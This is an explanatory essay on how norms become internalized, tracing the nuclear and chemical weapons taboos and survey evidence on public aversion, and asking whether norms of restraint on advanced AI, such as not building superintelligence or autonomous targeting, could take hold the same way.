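# Could restraint in AI become a taboo like those on nuclear and chemical weapons?

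## What it means for restraint to be internalized

A weapons taboo is a prohibition so deeply held that governments hardly consider breaking it. The best-known are the taboos on nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since 1945, and chemical weapons, which a few states have used but almost none will defend using. Fear of retaliation explains part of this restraint, but many scholars think that governments also came, over several decades, to see using these weapons as something a state does not do.

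Some people who want limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) hope for the same kind of restraint, in which governments, companies and engineers would leave certain systems unbuilt, or certain decisions in human hands, without anyone monitoring or forcing them. Others doubt that AI could ever carry such a stigma, or think that only threats and inspections will hold anyone back. Judging between these views requires knowing what it takes to internalize a rule. Political scientists have written a good deal on this since the 1990s, nearly always about states.

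### Norms, taboos and reasons for holding back

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) takes as standard the definition of a norm as a shared idea of proper behavior for a particular kind of actor, such as a state, a doctor or a soldier. Norms differ from other rules because they concern what actors ought to do. Actors who break a norm meet disapproval or stigma (moral disgrace), while those who keep it earn praise, unless the norm is so deeply internalized that keeping it draws no reaction. For example, nobody congratulates a government for not selling its prisoners into slavery. Calling something a norm doesn't mean endorsing it, since slavery itself once rested on norms that slaveholders and many others thought right.

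A taboo is an unusually strong norm. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, describes it as a prohibition that protects people from behavior they see as dangerous, and that typically covers things one does not do, say or touch. She argues that the nuclear taboo is the belief about using the weapons, not the record of nonuse, so many years without a nuclear attack do little by themselves to prove that a taboo exists. She also calls it a "bright line" norm, meaning that everyone can tell when someone has crossed from nonuse to use, and everyone expects the world to be different afterward.

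An actor may follow a rule because it fears punishment, because following the rule serves its interests, or because it believes the rule ought to be obeyed. Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), calls these motives coercion, self-interest and legitimacy. Legitimacy comes about through internalization, in which the actor absorbs a standard from outside and the standard then shapes how the actor sees its own interests. Researchers therefore cannot prove internalization by finding a state that obeys a rule against its interests, because a state that has internalized a rule counts following it among its interests.

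Each motive should lead to different conduct over time. When actors comply out of fear, Hurd expects heavy spending on surveillance and enforcement, and poor compliance whenever the enforcer isn't watching. Self-interested actors need less watching, but they keep recalculating and will drop the rule as soon as something else serves them better. An actor that regards the rule as legitimate complies out of habit, and breaking it would take deliberation and be psychologically difficult. A taboo is the extreme form of this last case, in which the forbidden act hardly comes up as an option. Actors can have several of these motives at once, and their motives can change. In Hurd's view, most social arrangements begin in coercion or self-interest and may acquire legitimacy later.

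At any one moment, though, it is hard to tell whether a state is restrained by fear, self-interest or acceptance of the rule. A missile that stays in its silo looks the same whatever the reason. Hurd considers five kinds of evidence and finds fault with each. High rates of compliance do not reveal the motive. Leaders' own explanations are more direct evidence, but leaders like to present themselves as good citizens or hard-headed bargainers. Excuses are more useful, because a government that breaks a rule but insists it stayed within the permitted limits concedes that the rule has some standing. Researchers can also look at whether other powerful actors defend a rule under attack, or try to show that neither fear nor self-interest fits the facts. Hurd adds that the difficulty does not justify assuming fear or self-interest by default.

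Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which in the 1990s explained why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in South Korea. Without an emerging norm against mines, it would have had nothing to explain. This excuse is also evidence that the norm was not a taboo for the US government, which had weighed the usefulness of the mines and kept them. For the nuclear case, Tannenwald combines evidence from what leaders and publics said, openly and in private, with evidence from agreements restricting the weapons and changes in military policy. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, instead ran a survey experiment and found that Americans had only a weak aversion to nuclear use and that their attitudes mostly followed military usefulness. The experiment measured the attitudes of the public, not those of the leaders who decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

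The best evidence that restraint has been internalized would be internal records showing that nobody proposed the forbidden act even when it was useful, safe from reprisal and easy to hide. Such records are rare. They are also ambiguous, since officials may not have proposed the act simply because they thought it was a bad idea.

### From campaign to habit

Internalization is the last of three stages that Finnemore and Sikkink identify in the life of a successful norm, after emergence and cascade. They argue that different people and motives drive each stage.

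While a norm is emerging, a few committed people, called norm entrepreneurs, name a problem and try to persuade governments to care about it. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. The idea that armies should spare medics and the wounded goes back largely to him. Norm entrepreneurs need an organization to work through, and they have to argue against existing norms. Dunant and his colleagues had to talk commanders out of treating captured medical staff as spoils of war.

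If enough states accept the norm, it reaches a tipping point. The best figures are for women's suffrage, which Finnemore and Sikkink take from a statistical study by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan. Twenty countries gave women the vote between 1848, when the Seneca Falls convention, an early women's rights meeting, was held in New York State, and 1930. Some forty-eight did so over the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home, but afterwards countries did so without such pressure.

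Twenty states made up about a third of the world's total in 1930. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that norms rarely tip before a third of all states have adopted them. About sixty states, again roughly a third, supported a ban on land mines by May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 accepted the treaty that December. They admit that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or can predict when one will. The one-third figure rests on a handful of successful campaigns, so it is a weak basis for prediction.

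It also matters which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. France and Britain were critical to the land-mine ban because they produced mines, while a country with no mines was not. A cascade does not require unanimity, and the land-mine norm spread although the United States refused to support the treaty. But where only a handful of countries can build a technology, a third of the world's governments could renounce it and have no effect if none of those countries joined them.

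In the cascade, governments adopt the norm mainly because they want to belong, and less because they have been persuaded. Other governments praise those that adopt it and censure those that do not. Approval from abroad also strengthens a government with its own citizens, and leaders want to think well of themselves. If the process runs to its end, people largely stop arguing about the norm, as they have about whether women should vote, and compliance becomes, in Finnemore and Sikkink's phrase, "almost automatic". They attribute this last step largely to habit and to the professions, which teach their members what to value as well as how to do the job. Doctors learn to put life above all else, for example, and soldiers learn to sacrifice it for strategic goals.

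García Iommi (2020), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, objects to that phrase. She counts a norm as internalized when it is formally valid and those it concerns recognize and endorse it in their own culture. They may still violate it, and they continue to dispute how it applies. She develops this argument using the prohibition of torture, and adds a fourth stage, regression, in which a norm becomes obsolete, changes or is replaced. A scholar interviewed in *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, published by IGCC, a University of California research institute, similarly argues that because there are many conflicting norms, leaders can choose the one that suits their purpose. For example, a general who wants to use a forbidden weapon can appeal to the duty to defend the country.

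The objection is a good one, and it implies that internalization is easier to achieve but less secure. People may fully accept a norm and still disagree about what it covers. A norm against some use of AI could likewise be internalized and later lose that acceptance.

### Which norms spread

Many campaigns never reach a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink collect from the research of their time a number of features that seem to improve a norm's chances, including several that Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink proposed in *Activists beyond Borders*. A norm does better when:

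- it is clear and specific, so that people can agree on what would break it
- it protects vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm
- the causal chain from the act to that harm is short
- it gives people equal opportunity under the law
- it fits with norms that people already accept
- it claims to be good for everyone everywhere, and not just in one culture
- it has been around for a while and has survived challenges
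- states that others regard as successful already hold it
- governments feel unsure of their standing and want approval from abroad
- a war or an economic collapse has discredited older ideas.

The items on bodily harm, the short causal chain and legal equality come from Keck and Sikkink. They help explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage reached a tipping point but the temperance campaign did not, even though many of the same people worked on all three. Temperance presumably failed because the drinker seemed to be the main victim. Norms against drinking and smoking gained force once the public learned that both could harm innocent bystanders, through fetal alcohol syndrome and secondhand smoke.

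How well a new norm fits existing ones depends partly on how campaigners present it. Finnemore and Sikkink report that opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress while they used that name, because many societies approve of circumcising boys. They won far more support when they called the practice mutilation and violence against women. Price (2003), in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, calls connecting a new norm to an established one "grafting". In one of his examples, norms against extrajudicial killing spread quickly because they built on human rights standards that governments had already accepted.

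There are two reasons to use the list with care. First, Price sees some merit in the complaint that this kind of research seldom looks at norms that failed, so nobody knows how many of those were also clear, humane and well connected. Second, in his earlier work on chemical weapons, he denied that a norm's content determines whether it succeeds. He argued that gas is no more terrible than other weapons that armies use freely. The norm against gas was helped by an association with poison, which older rules had already prohibited. So a norm that scores well on the list may still fail, and people can build some of the features over time.

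### Four kinds of AI restraint

Restraint in AI could mean several different things, and a few technical terms help to distinguish them. Developers train a modern AI model by using software that works through enormous quantities of text, images or practice tasks and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Few organizations have enough compute, meaning specialized chips and the computing power they supply, to train models at the largest scale. The finished weights are a file. Running the model takes much less compute than training it, and anyone who has that compute and a copy of the file can use the model. If the developer publishes the file, the model is called open-weight.

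The most sweeping restraint would be not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The firms that train the largest models would have to internalize this norm, as would any government able to fund or order such a project. Researchers matter too, because no project can go ahead without them. The public would matter because its condemnation would disgrace any company or government that tried. Many countries lack the chips or expertise to build superintelligence, so their abstaining would not show restraint.

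A narrower norm would forbid handing AI research over to AI. When AI helps to build more capable AI, researchers call it recursive self-improvement, and the worry is that people would lose control of the process. Researchers and managers inside laboratories make the relevant decisions, often in the course of ordinary work. A law could help to define the violation, but they would have to internalize the norm much as doctors internalize medical ethics, by learning it as part of the profession and upholding it through disapproval of colleagues who break it. Finnemore and Sikkink's discussion of professions is therefore more relevant here than their count of the states that adopt a norm.

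Only the nine governments that have nuclear weapons, and their military commands, could let machines launch them. Whether those nine accepted a norm against doing so would matter more than whether a third of the world's states did. Many more groups could break a norm against letting machines choose human targets, including any armed force or militia that acquires autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each one. Officers would have to internalize that norm, along with the companies that make the weapons and the governments that buy them.

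Norms on launch decisions and on human targets restrict what people do with machines they are still allowed to own. Tannenwald notes that the nuclear taboo similarly rules out first use, while the nuclear powers keep their weapons and prepare to use them. A norm against superintelligence would have to take hold earlier, to stop people from building it.

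## How the nuclear and chemical weapons taboos formed, and how deep they go

Governments agreed to ban poison-gas shells in 1899, before anyone had made one fit for battle, but armies still used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. The nuclear taboo formed only after the United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs, and despite the American public's general approval of the bombings. Both taboos took decades to form and depended partly on chance.

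### How nuclear weapons came to seem different

According to Tannenwald, about 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) compares responses to a 1945 poll question that was asked again in 2015. The share of respondents who thought the United States should have dropped many more atomic bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender fell from nearly a quarter to about 3 percent.

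In 1945, the atomic bombings seemed less of a break with ordinary warfare than they do now. American incendiary bombs had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single raid that March, at least as many as died immediately in Hiroshima. President Harry Truman first justified the atomic attacks as repayment for Pearl Harbor and Japanese atrocities, and didn't argue until October that they had saved American lives. Hardly anyone protested except pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists.

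Strategic bombing and poison gas were two precedents for how the atomic bomb might be treated after the war. The US Air Force saw the bomb as an addition to strategic bombing and planned to drop it on enemy cities, as it had in Japan. Armies had used gas heavily in the First World War but mostly avoided it in the Second. In June 1945 the Franck report, written by a group of scientists working on the bomb, suggested that the public might come to disapprove of atomic weapons as it did of gas. US officials worried about the same comparison. When reports of radiation sickness arrived from Japan, the War Department played down the evidence, apparently to stop people from thinking of the bomb as a kind of poison.

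Tannenwald traces the taboo to public pressure, to states' attempts to discredit their rivals' weapons, to the beliefs of individual leaders, and to non-use itself, which over the years turned from a habit into an obligation. Truman's beliefs mattered early. The day after Nagasaki he halted atomic attacks, telling his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he put the bombs in the custody of a civilian commission and kept the decision to use them for himself. He also began an enormous nuclear buildup, but Tannenwald thinks his early decisions mattered so much that the taboo might never have developed if Dwight Eisenhower had been president before him.

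The United Nations put nuclear weapons in the same category as gas, which was already disreputable. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons and others "adaptable to mass destruction". Vannevar Bush, an American science official, had drafted that phrase mainly with biological weapons in mind. In August 1948 a UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with comparable destructive effects. The definition covered atomic bombs of any size.

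Shaming a rival was mostly a Soviet tactic. The Soviet Union had a larger conventional army than the United States and relied less on nuclear weapons, so it had little to lose by proposing to ban their use, even while it was building its own. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council launched a petition against the bomb that 500 million people signed, according to Tannenwald. American officials called all this propaganda, and they were largely right, but they still had to answer it. Both superpowers felt obliged to attend disarmament talks that neither had much faith in. The propaganda worked because many people who had no sympathy for the Soviet Union were also worried about nuclear weapons.

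Public pressure grew after the first US hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Open-air tests were scattering radioactive fallout around the world, and scientists had already found strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. Groups such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain organized marches and petitions, and the physician Albert Schweitzer appealed by radio for an end to testing. People began to see nuclear weapons less as very large explosives and more as something insidious, like poison. From the mid-1950s, polls showed that a majority of Americans opposed using the weapons first, well before most of their leaders considered ruling out first use.

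Meanwhile, Eisenhower's administration was trying to get nuclear weapons accepted as ordinary weapons. "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo," the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council in 1953. He argued in speeches and articles that the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons was false. Under a policy directive of October 1953, the armed forces were to treat nuclear weapons as available for use like other munitions. In December 1954 NATO adopted plans to answer a Soviet conventional attack with tactical nuclear weapons, smaller ones for use on the battlefield. Admiral Arthur Radford, the most senior US military officer, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them.

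He did not succeed. In May 1957 Dulles conceded that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars, and that using them would make the United States look like a ruthless military power, as Germany had earlier. Eisenhower remarked in 1958 that world opinion was more powerful than the new thermonuclear weapons in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. Neither man shared the public's objection to using nuclear weapons. In Hurd's terms, they complied out of self-interest, because other people's disapproval had made nuclear use politically damaging. A taboo can therefore restrain leaders who have not internalized it, at least while others have.

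Not using nuclear weapons in one crisis also made it harder to justify using them in the next. US leaders held back in the Korean War, in 1954 when French forces faced defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, and in confrontations with China over islands in the Taiwan Strait. After the Korean War, the US military chiefs worried about the precedent it had set and asked for a clearer decision that nuclear weapons would be available.

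In the 1960s, US officials came closer to internalizing the taboo. Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, who ran the US defense and state departments under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, both made it known that they would never advise a president to use nuclear weapons first. Rusk later wrote that the United States would have worn "the mark of Cain" for generations if it had used them. Both men objected on moral as well as military grounds, and they blocked small nuclear weapons and had existing ones fitted with electronic locks. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also frightened both superpowers into seeking agreements. According to Tannenwald, the United States first accepted a legal limit on nuclear use in 1967, in the treaty for a nuclear-free zone in Latin America.

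She thinks the fate of the neutron bomb is hard to explain without a taboo. The bomb was a small nuclear weapon that produced less blast and more radiation than existing warheads, and in principle an army could have used it more discriminately. But when the United States proposed to deploy it in Europe in 1977 and 1978, critics said that it would make nuclear war seem more acceptable and blur the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. President Jimmy Carter gave it up. People had come to object to nuclear weapons as a category, and a less destructive one alarmed them more because leaders might actually use it.

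Not all leaders had internalized the taboo, however. In 1972 President Richard Nixon talked to his adviser Henry Kissinger about using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam. In Tannenwald's reading, he was bluffing, and both men knew that other people's beliefs constrained them even if they didn't share them. Most of her evidence concerns the United States. She finds signs of the taboo in Israel, whose leaders were reluctant to consider nuclear use in the wars of 1967 and 1973, but she is less sure about India and Pakistan, which have threatened each other in crises. The nuclear powers have never accepted a general legal ban. More than 120 states voted in 2017 for a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

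### How chemical weapons became illegitimate

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments pledged not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, though no army had such a shell at the time. Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, contrasts this pledge with the conference's rule against poison, which delegates adopted without real discussion because the moral prohibition was so old that it needed no defense.

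Alfred Mahan, a naval strategist representing the United States, objected to the gas declaration. He argued that nobody could call a weapon inhumane before it existed, and that people had once called firearms inhumane too. The United States rejected the ban in 1899 and again at the second conference in 1907. One of its representatives noticed "a certain disposition" to "attach odium" to the American position, which suggests that the stigma was already starting to form before the weapon existed.

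In April 1915 German troops near Ypres, Belgium, opened thousands of cylinders and let chlorine drift over the Allied lines. Germany argued that it had complied with the 1899 Hague declaration on asphyxiating gases, which mentioned only projectiles. Both sides were soon firing gas shells. By the usual estimates, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the war and injured around a million, a small share of the total casualties.

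Price thinks the ban on gas mattered even though it failed its first test so badly, because it made the use of gas a violation of an existing rule and not merely the arrival of a new weapon. By contrast, nobody had promised not to build tanks, which appeared in the same war. Opponents of gas could also appeal to the old horror of poison, and Price observes that they rarely compared the effects of gas with those of high explosives. Those who wanted to keep gas made that comparison constantly because it favored their case.

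Some evidence suggests that the nature of the weapon mattered more than this account implies. During the Crimean War of the 1850s, Britain rejected a proposal to use choking smoke from ships on the ground that no honorable combatant could use such means. No treaty yet mentioned gas, so the revulsion must have come from somewhere else. It may have come from the association with poison, in which case the example supports Price.

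The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but allowed states to make and keep them. Most of the powers that joined reserved the right to disregard the ban against anyone who broke it, which turned it into a promise not to use gas first. The United States signed but, after lobbying by the chemical industry and others, did not ratify until 1975. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. Both had signed the Protocol, and both were attacking people who could not retaliate with gas. Price describes the taboo as a mark of "civilized" conduct, and such a standard gives the least protection to people the attacker considers uncivilized.

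European armies entered the Second World War expecting gas attacks, but they made no significant use of gas against each other on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation was one reason, but Price also cites evidence that legal restraints helped give chemical weapons a low priority in German military planning before the war. The norm thus had an indirect effect, since armies that had neglected gas were poorly prepared to use it when the fighting began. This restraint doesn't imply a general revulsion at killing with gas, because Germany murdered millions of people with it in extermination camps.

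Deterrence explains less of the American restraint toward Japan. By the end of the war, some of the other restraints were also weakening. President Franklin Roosevelt, a firm opponent of gas, had died, and racist propaganda had made using it more acceptable to the public. The United States still didn't use gas, and Price attributes much of this to luck, because the circumstances most likely to break the taboo never arose. People later cited past non-use as a reason to condemn chemical weapons. At a US Senate hearing on Iraq in 1990, speakers said the weapons must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used them, though no one in the room knew why he hadn't.

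The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, extended the ban to developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons. It defines them by a chemical's intended purpose rather than by a fixed list. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check that states comply. By 2023 the Convention had 193 members, and that July the United States destroyed the last of the members' declared stockpiles.

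For chemical weapons, a ban on use came almost seventy years before a general ban on possession. Nuclear restraint also began with use but has not gone further. Tannenwald expects banning the use of nuclear weapons to remain easier than banning the weapons themselves, partly because governments fear that a rival would secretly rearm. A norm against building superintelligence would have to prohibit the technology itself, which took longest for chemical weapons and has not happened for nuclear weapons.

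### Chemical attacks since the 1980s

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran for much of their 1980–1988 war, and in March 1988 it killed several thousand people in a chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja. Western governments, which preferred Iraq to Iran, responded weakly, and Iraq suffered few penalties at the time. But the attacks gave governments a reason to finish negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and 149 states met in Paris in January 1989 to reaffirm the Geneva Protocol.

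Syria was a harder test of the completed regime. In August 2013 an attack with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus (more than 1,400 by the US estimate). The United States threatened to bomb Syria. Under a US-Russian deal, Syria joined the Convention and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it had not declared everything. International investigators later blamed its forces for several more attacks with sarin and chlorine, including one that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. Syria denied carrying out any of the attacks.

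The United States responded to Syria's chemical attacks by firing missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. After Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN-backed body that assigned blame for the attacks, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the OPCW the power to assign blame itself. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any member. None of these measures stopped the attacks when it would have helped most. But the Syrian government never claimed a right to use gas, and the government that replaced it in December 2024 promised to help find and destroy the remaining chemical weapons.

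In Ukraine the chemicals have mostly been milder. Police can legally use tear gas, but the Convention forbids it as a method of warfare because soldiers can use it to drive an enemy out of cover and into gunfire. OPCW laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the Ukrainian front line in 2024 and 2025, but the inspectors had no mandate to assign blame. The United States has accused Russia of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and Dutch and German intelligence agencies reported in 2025 that the practice had become widespread. Russia denies the accusations. In 2023 it failed to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council for the first time.

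By Hurd's test, these denials are a sign that the rule still has some standing. In Vietnam, the United States similarly maintained that its use of riot-control agents and defoliants was not chemical warfare. The norm seems weakest for milder agents like these. A tear-gas grenade dropped from a drone causes much less outrage than sarin, and each use makes the next one look more routine. Opponents of the neutron bomb and "mini-nukes" fear that these weapons would weaken the nuclear taboo in the same way.

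The prohibition on chemical weapons has survived many violations, but it has not reliably protected people whose enemies thought they could use the weapons without being punished. It is internalized in García Iommi's sense, since nearly every government endorses it, even though some break it. It falls short of a taboo in the stricter sense, because the Iraqi and Syrian governments clearly did consider using chemical weapons.

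### Taboo, tradition or deterrence

Deterrence could by itself explain why the superpowers never fought a nuclear war, since each could expect nuclear retaliation if it attacked the other. It doesn't so easily explain restraint toward countries that could not strike back. The United States did not use the bomb in Korea or Vietnam, and the Soviet Union lost a long war in Afghanistan while acting, in Tannenwald's description, as if its nuclear weapons did not exist.

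A skeptic can answer that leaders had practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons in each case. American bombs were scarce during the Korean War, and the government wanted to keep them for a possible war with the Soviet Union. A secret 1967 study for the US military concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage in Vietnam. Guerrillas in a jungle or on a mountainside make poor targets. Nobody can show from these cases what a leader would have done if the weapon had been useful and safe.

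The economist Thomas Schelling offered a different explanation that does not rely on morality or on deterrence alone. Enemies in a limited war often want to keep it limited but cannot negotiate the limits, so they look for a line that both sides will recognize, which Schelling called a focal point. "No nuclear weapons" is a good focal point because it is simple. A rule that allowed small nuclear weapons, or a few of them, would raise the questions of how small and how many. Schelling made the same argument about gas.

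Tannenwald replies that focal points depend on what people have learned to notice. The line between nuclear and conventional weapons did not always exist, and Dulles spent years trying to erase it. Her reply mostly adds to Schelling's account of why the line settled at zero use, by explaining how zero became the obvious place for it. Schelling himself thought revulsion had played a part.

T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), accepts that there is a norm but thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. He argues that leaders held back largely because using the bomb would have ruined their country's reputation and set a precedent for others. This repeated restraint created a tradition that now has some force of its own, though leaders have considered breaking it. Scott Sagan, who co-wrote *Atomic Aversion*, has also preferred to call it a tradition based on prudence.

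Tannenwald's best reply is that leaders were already complaining of a taboo in the early 1950s, when a few years of non-use had hardly established a tradition. She grants that a prohibition that coexists with thousands of warheads is not fully robust. But she thinks it has gradually ruled out uses that planners once considered reasonable, such as battlefield strikes in small wars, leaving only use as a last resort.

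The two accounts also differ on what happens after a violation. A tradition that rests on precedent should collapse once someone breaks it, because others then feel free to follow, but a taboo can survive. For example, revelations of child abuse by Catholic priests did not make people more tolerant of child abuse. Tannenwald thinks the nuclear taboo might survive an attack by terrorists or an outcast state if other governments treated it as an aberration and refused to retaliate with nuclear weapons. But she considers it more fragile than ordinary taboos, since a nuclear attack would be extremely public and there are few states to uphold the rule, so even a limited use might destroy it.

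By this test, the chemical prohibition is more clearly a taboo than the nuclear one. States broke it on a vast scale in the First World War, and again in Ethiopia, Iran and Syria, and each time most other governments continued to treat gas as illegitimate. The nuclear norm has never had to recover from a comparable violation. It has faced nuclear threats, especially since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in November of that year the G20 leaders declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Their declaration is evidence that powerful states will defend the norm, though a government acting only from prudence would have signed it too.

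An older argument holds that states give up only weapons that work poorly. Gas is a fair example, because masks and shifting winds make it unreliable against a modern army. States kept using it against unprotected people, where it worked much better. Nuclear weapons fit the argument badly, since nobody doubts their destructive power. They fit better if "working well" includes achieving something a government would want afterward.

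The evidence on leaders therefore supports a mixed explanation of their restraint. Deterrence accounts for much of the restraint between nuclear powers. Eisenhower and Nixon, facing weaker enemies, seem to have worried mainly about what others would think of them, while McNamara and Rusk come closest to having truly internalized the taboo. This is fairly encouraging for AI, because it means a norm can restrain behavior before everyone believes in it. Restraint without that belief is less secure, though, for the reasons Hurd gives.

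### What surveys show about the public

If other people's disapproval held leaders back, the strength of that disapproval matters. Research on the nuclear taboo began with leaders' decisions and later turned to survey experiments on ordinary citizens. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, describes the survey work as a second wave.

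*Atomic Aversion*, by Press, Sagan and Valentino, began much of this research. The researchers gave Americans two scenarios. In one, the terrorist group al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. In the other, it had killed large numbers of Americans on a cruise ship, and the United States was about to retaliate against a base in Syria. Respondents could choose a nuclear or a conventional strike, either of which would kill Syrian civilians. The researchers gave randomly selected groups different odds of success for each strike and kept everything else the same.

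The political scientist Erik Voeten summarized the working paper in *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (Washington Monthly, 2011). When a nuclear and a conventional strike were equally likely to succeed, relatively few people preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of success and the conventional strike 70 percent, a small majority preferred the nuclear strike, and the majority grew as the gap widened. An advantage of twenty percentage points should not be enough to overcome a true taboo. Most of those who still chose the conventional strike said they feared setting a precedent, and few gave moral reasons.

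*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) then recreated Truman's choice. In its scenario, the United States is at war with Iran and can either continue an invasion in which some 20,000 American soldiers would die or drop a nuclear bomb on a city to try to end the war. As The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports, fewer than half of respondents preferred a nuclear attack that would kill two million civilians. But about 59 percent said they would support a president who ordered one. The gap suggests that some of the support was deference to the president. Sagan and Valentino concluded that most of the US public "has not internalized either a belief in the nuclear taboo" or a strong norm against killing civilians. Other researchers have used variations of the scenario since 2019, and *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) draws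 on them to study the psychology of support for nuclear use.

Other survey questions get very different answers. In a survey of 1,500 Americans by the Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst, 83 percent said that it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area where civilians live. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* (Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 65 percent of Americans wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons by treaty. The paper's own survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries found broad support for both deterrence and disarmament. Many people seem to endorse the rule in general but would make an exception when they picture 20,000 dead soldiers, which is exactly the situation in which a taboo is supposed to hold.

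A newer experiment found much stronger aversion. For *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) surveyed 1,046 American adults in January 2023 about an imaginary conflict in which China and Russia were fighting Japan over resources in the East China Sea. Each respondent saw ten pairs of possible US strikes on a munitions factory, rated every strike from 1 to 5 and chose one from each pair. In this conjoint experiment, the researchers randomly varied several features of the strikes to separate their effects: the target country, the weapon (one of six types), the chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and whether the strike would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people.

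| Change to the strike | Average change in approval, in points |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 (not statistically significant) |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapons | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapons | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional weapons | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional weapons | −0.91 |
| 95 percent chance of success instead of 65 | +0.18 |
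| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

When respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike with a high chance of success and a non-nuclear strike with a moderate chance, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76 percent of the time. This is nearly the reverse of the result in *Atomic Aversion*. Allison and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Their respondents could choose from several other weapons instead of one, and sometimes saw nuclear strikes that were less effective than the alternative. The enemy also had nuclear weapons, unlike al-Qaeda, the enemy in *Atomic Aversion*.

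The researchers describe casualties as the strongest influence on support, and 71 percent of respondents said the number of deaths was very important to them. But in the table, switching from conventional to nuclear weapons reduces approval more than raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount". People may be reacting to the nuclear label more than they realize.

Part of that reaction could still be about casualties, because someone who reads that a nuclear strike will kill only "some" people may not believe it. A nuclear strike scores 1.11 points below a conventional one when both would kill "some" people, and 0.70 points below when both would kill "a massive amount". As a rough estimate, disbelief may explain over a third of the first gap, but most of it remains when both death tolls are described as massive.

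Fear of retaliation is harder to rule out. Respondents thought a significant counterattack about equally likely after a conventional strike (87.1 percent) and a chemical one (87.6 percent), and they expected it slightly less often after a nuclear strike than after a biological one. Allison and colleagues infer that the risk of retaliation doesn't drive the aversion. But they did not ask how bad the counterattack would be, and someone who expects nuclear retaliation for a nuclear strike has a selfish reason to oppose the strike.

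Public aversion also matched the law only loosely. Most countries have banned cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, but less than a third of respondents strongly supported such a ban. More than two-thirds strongly supported bans on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. People were at least as comfortable with cyberattacks as with conventional attacks, probably because they see cyberattacks as bloodless. The experiment did not test military AI, but Allison and colleagues expect that more precise weapons, including those with AI targeting, may seem more usable. If so, the public might object less to AI weapons as they improve.

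In an earlier study, Michal Smetana and colleagues found that Americans disliked chemical weapons even more than nuclear ones, perhaps because they associate gas with "rogue" states. Which weapon people dislike more may depend on what a survey brings to mind. In another study, Christopher Blair and colleagues judged that many people who say they oppose chemical weapons are insincere. All of these experiments gave hypothetical choices to people with no responsibility for the outcome, and the panel that Allison and colleagues used was not a random sample of the population.

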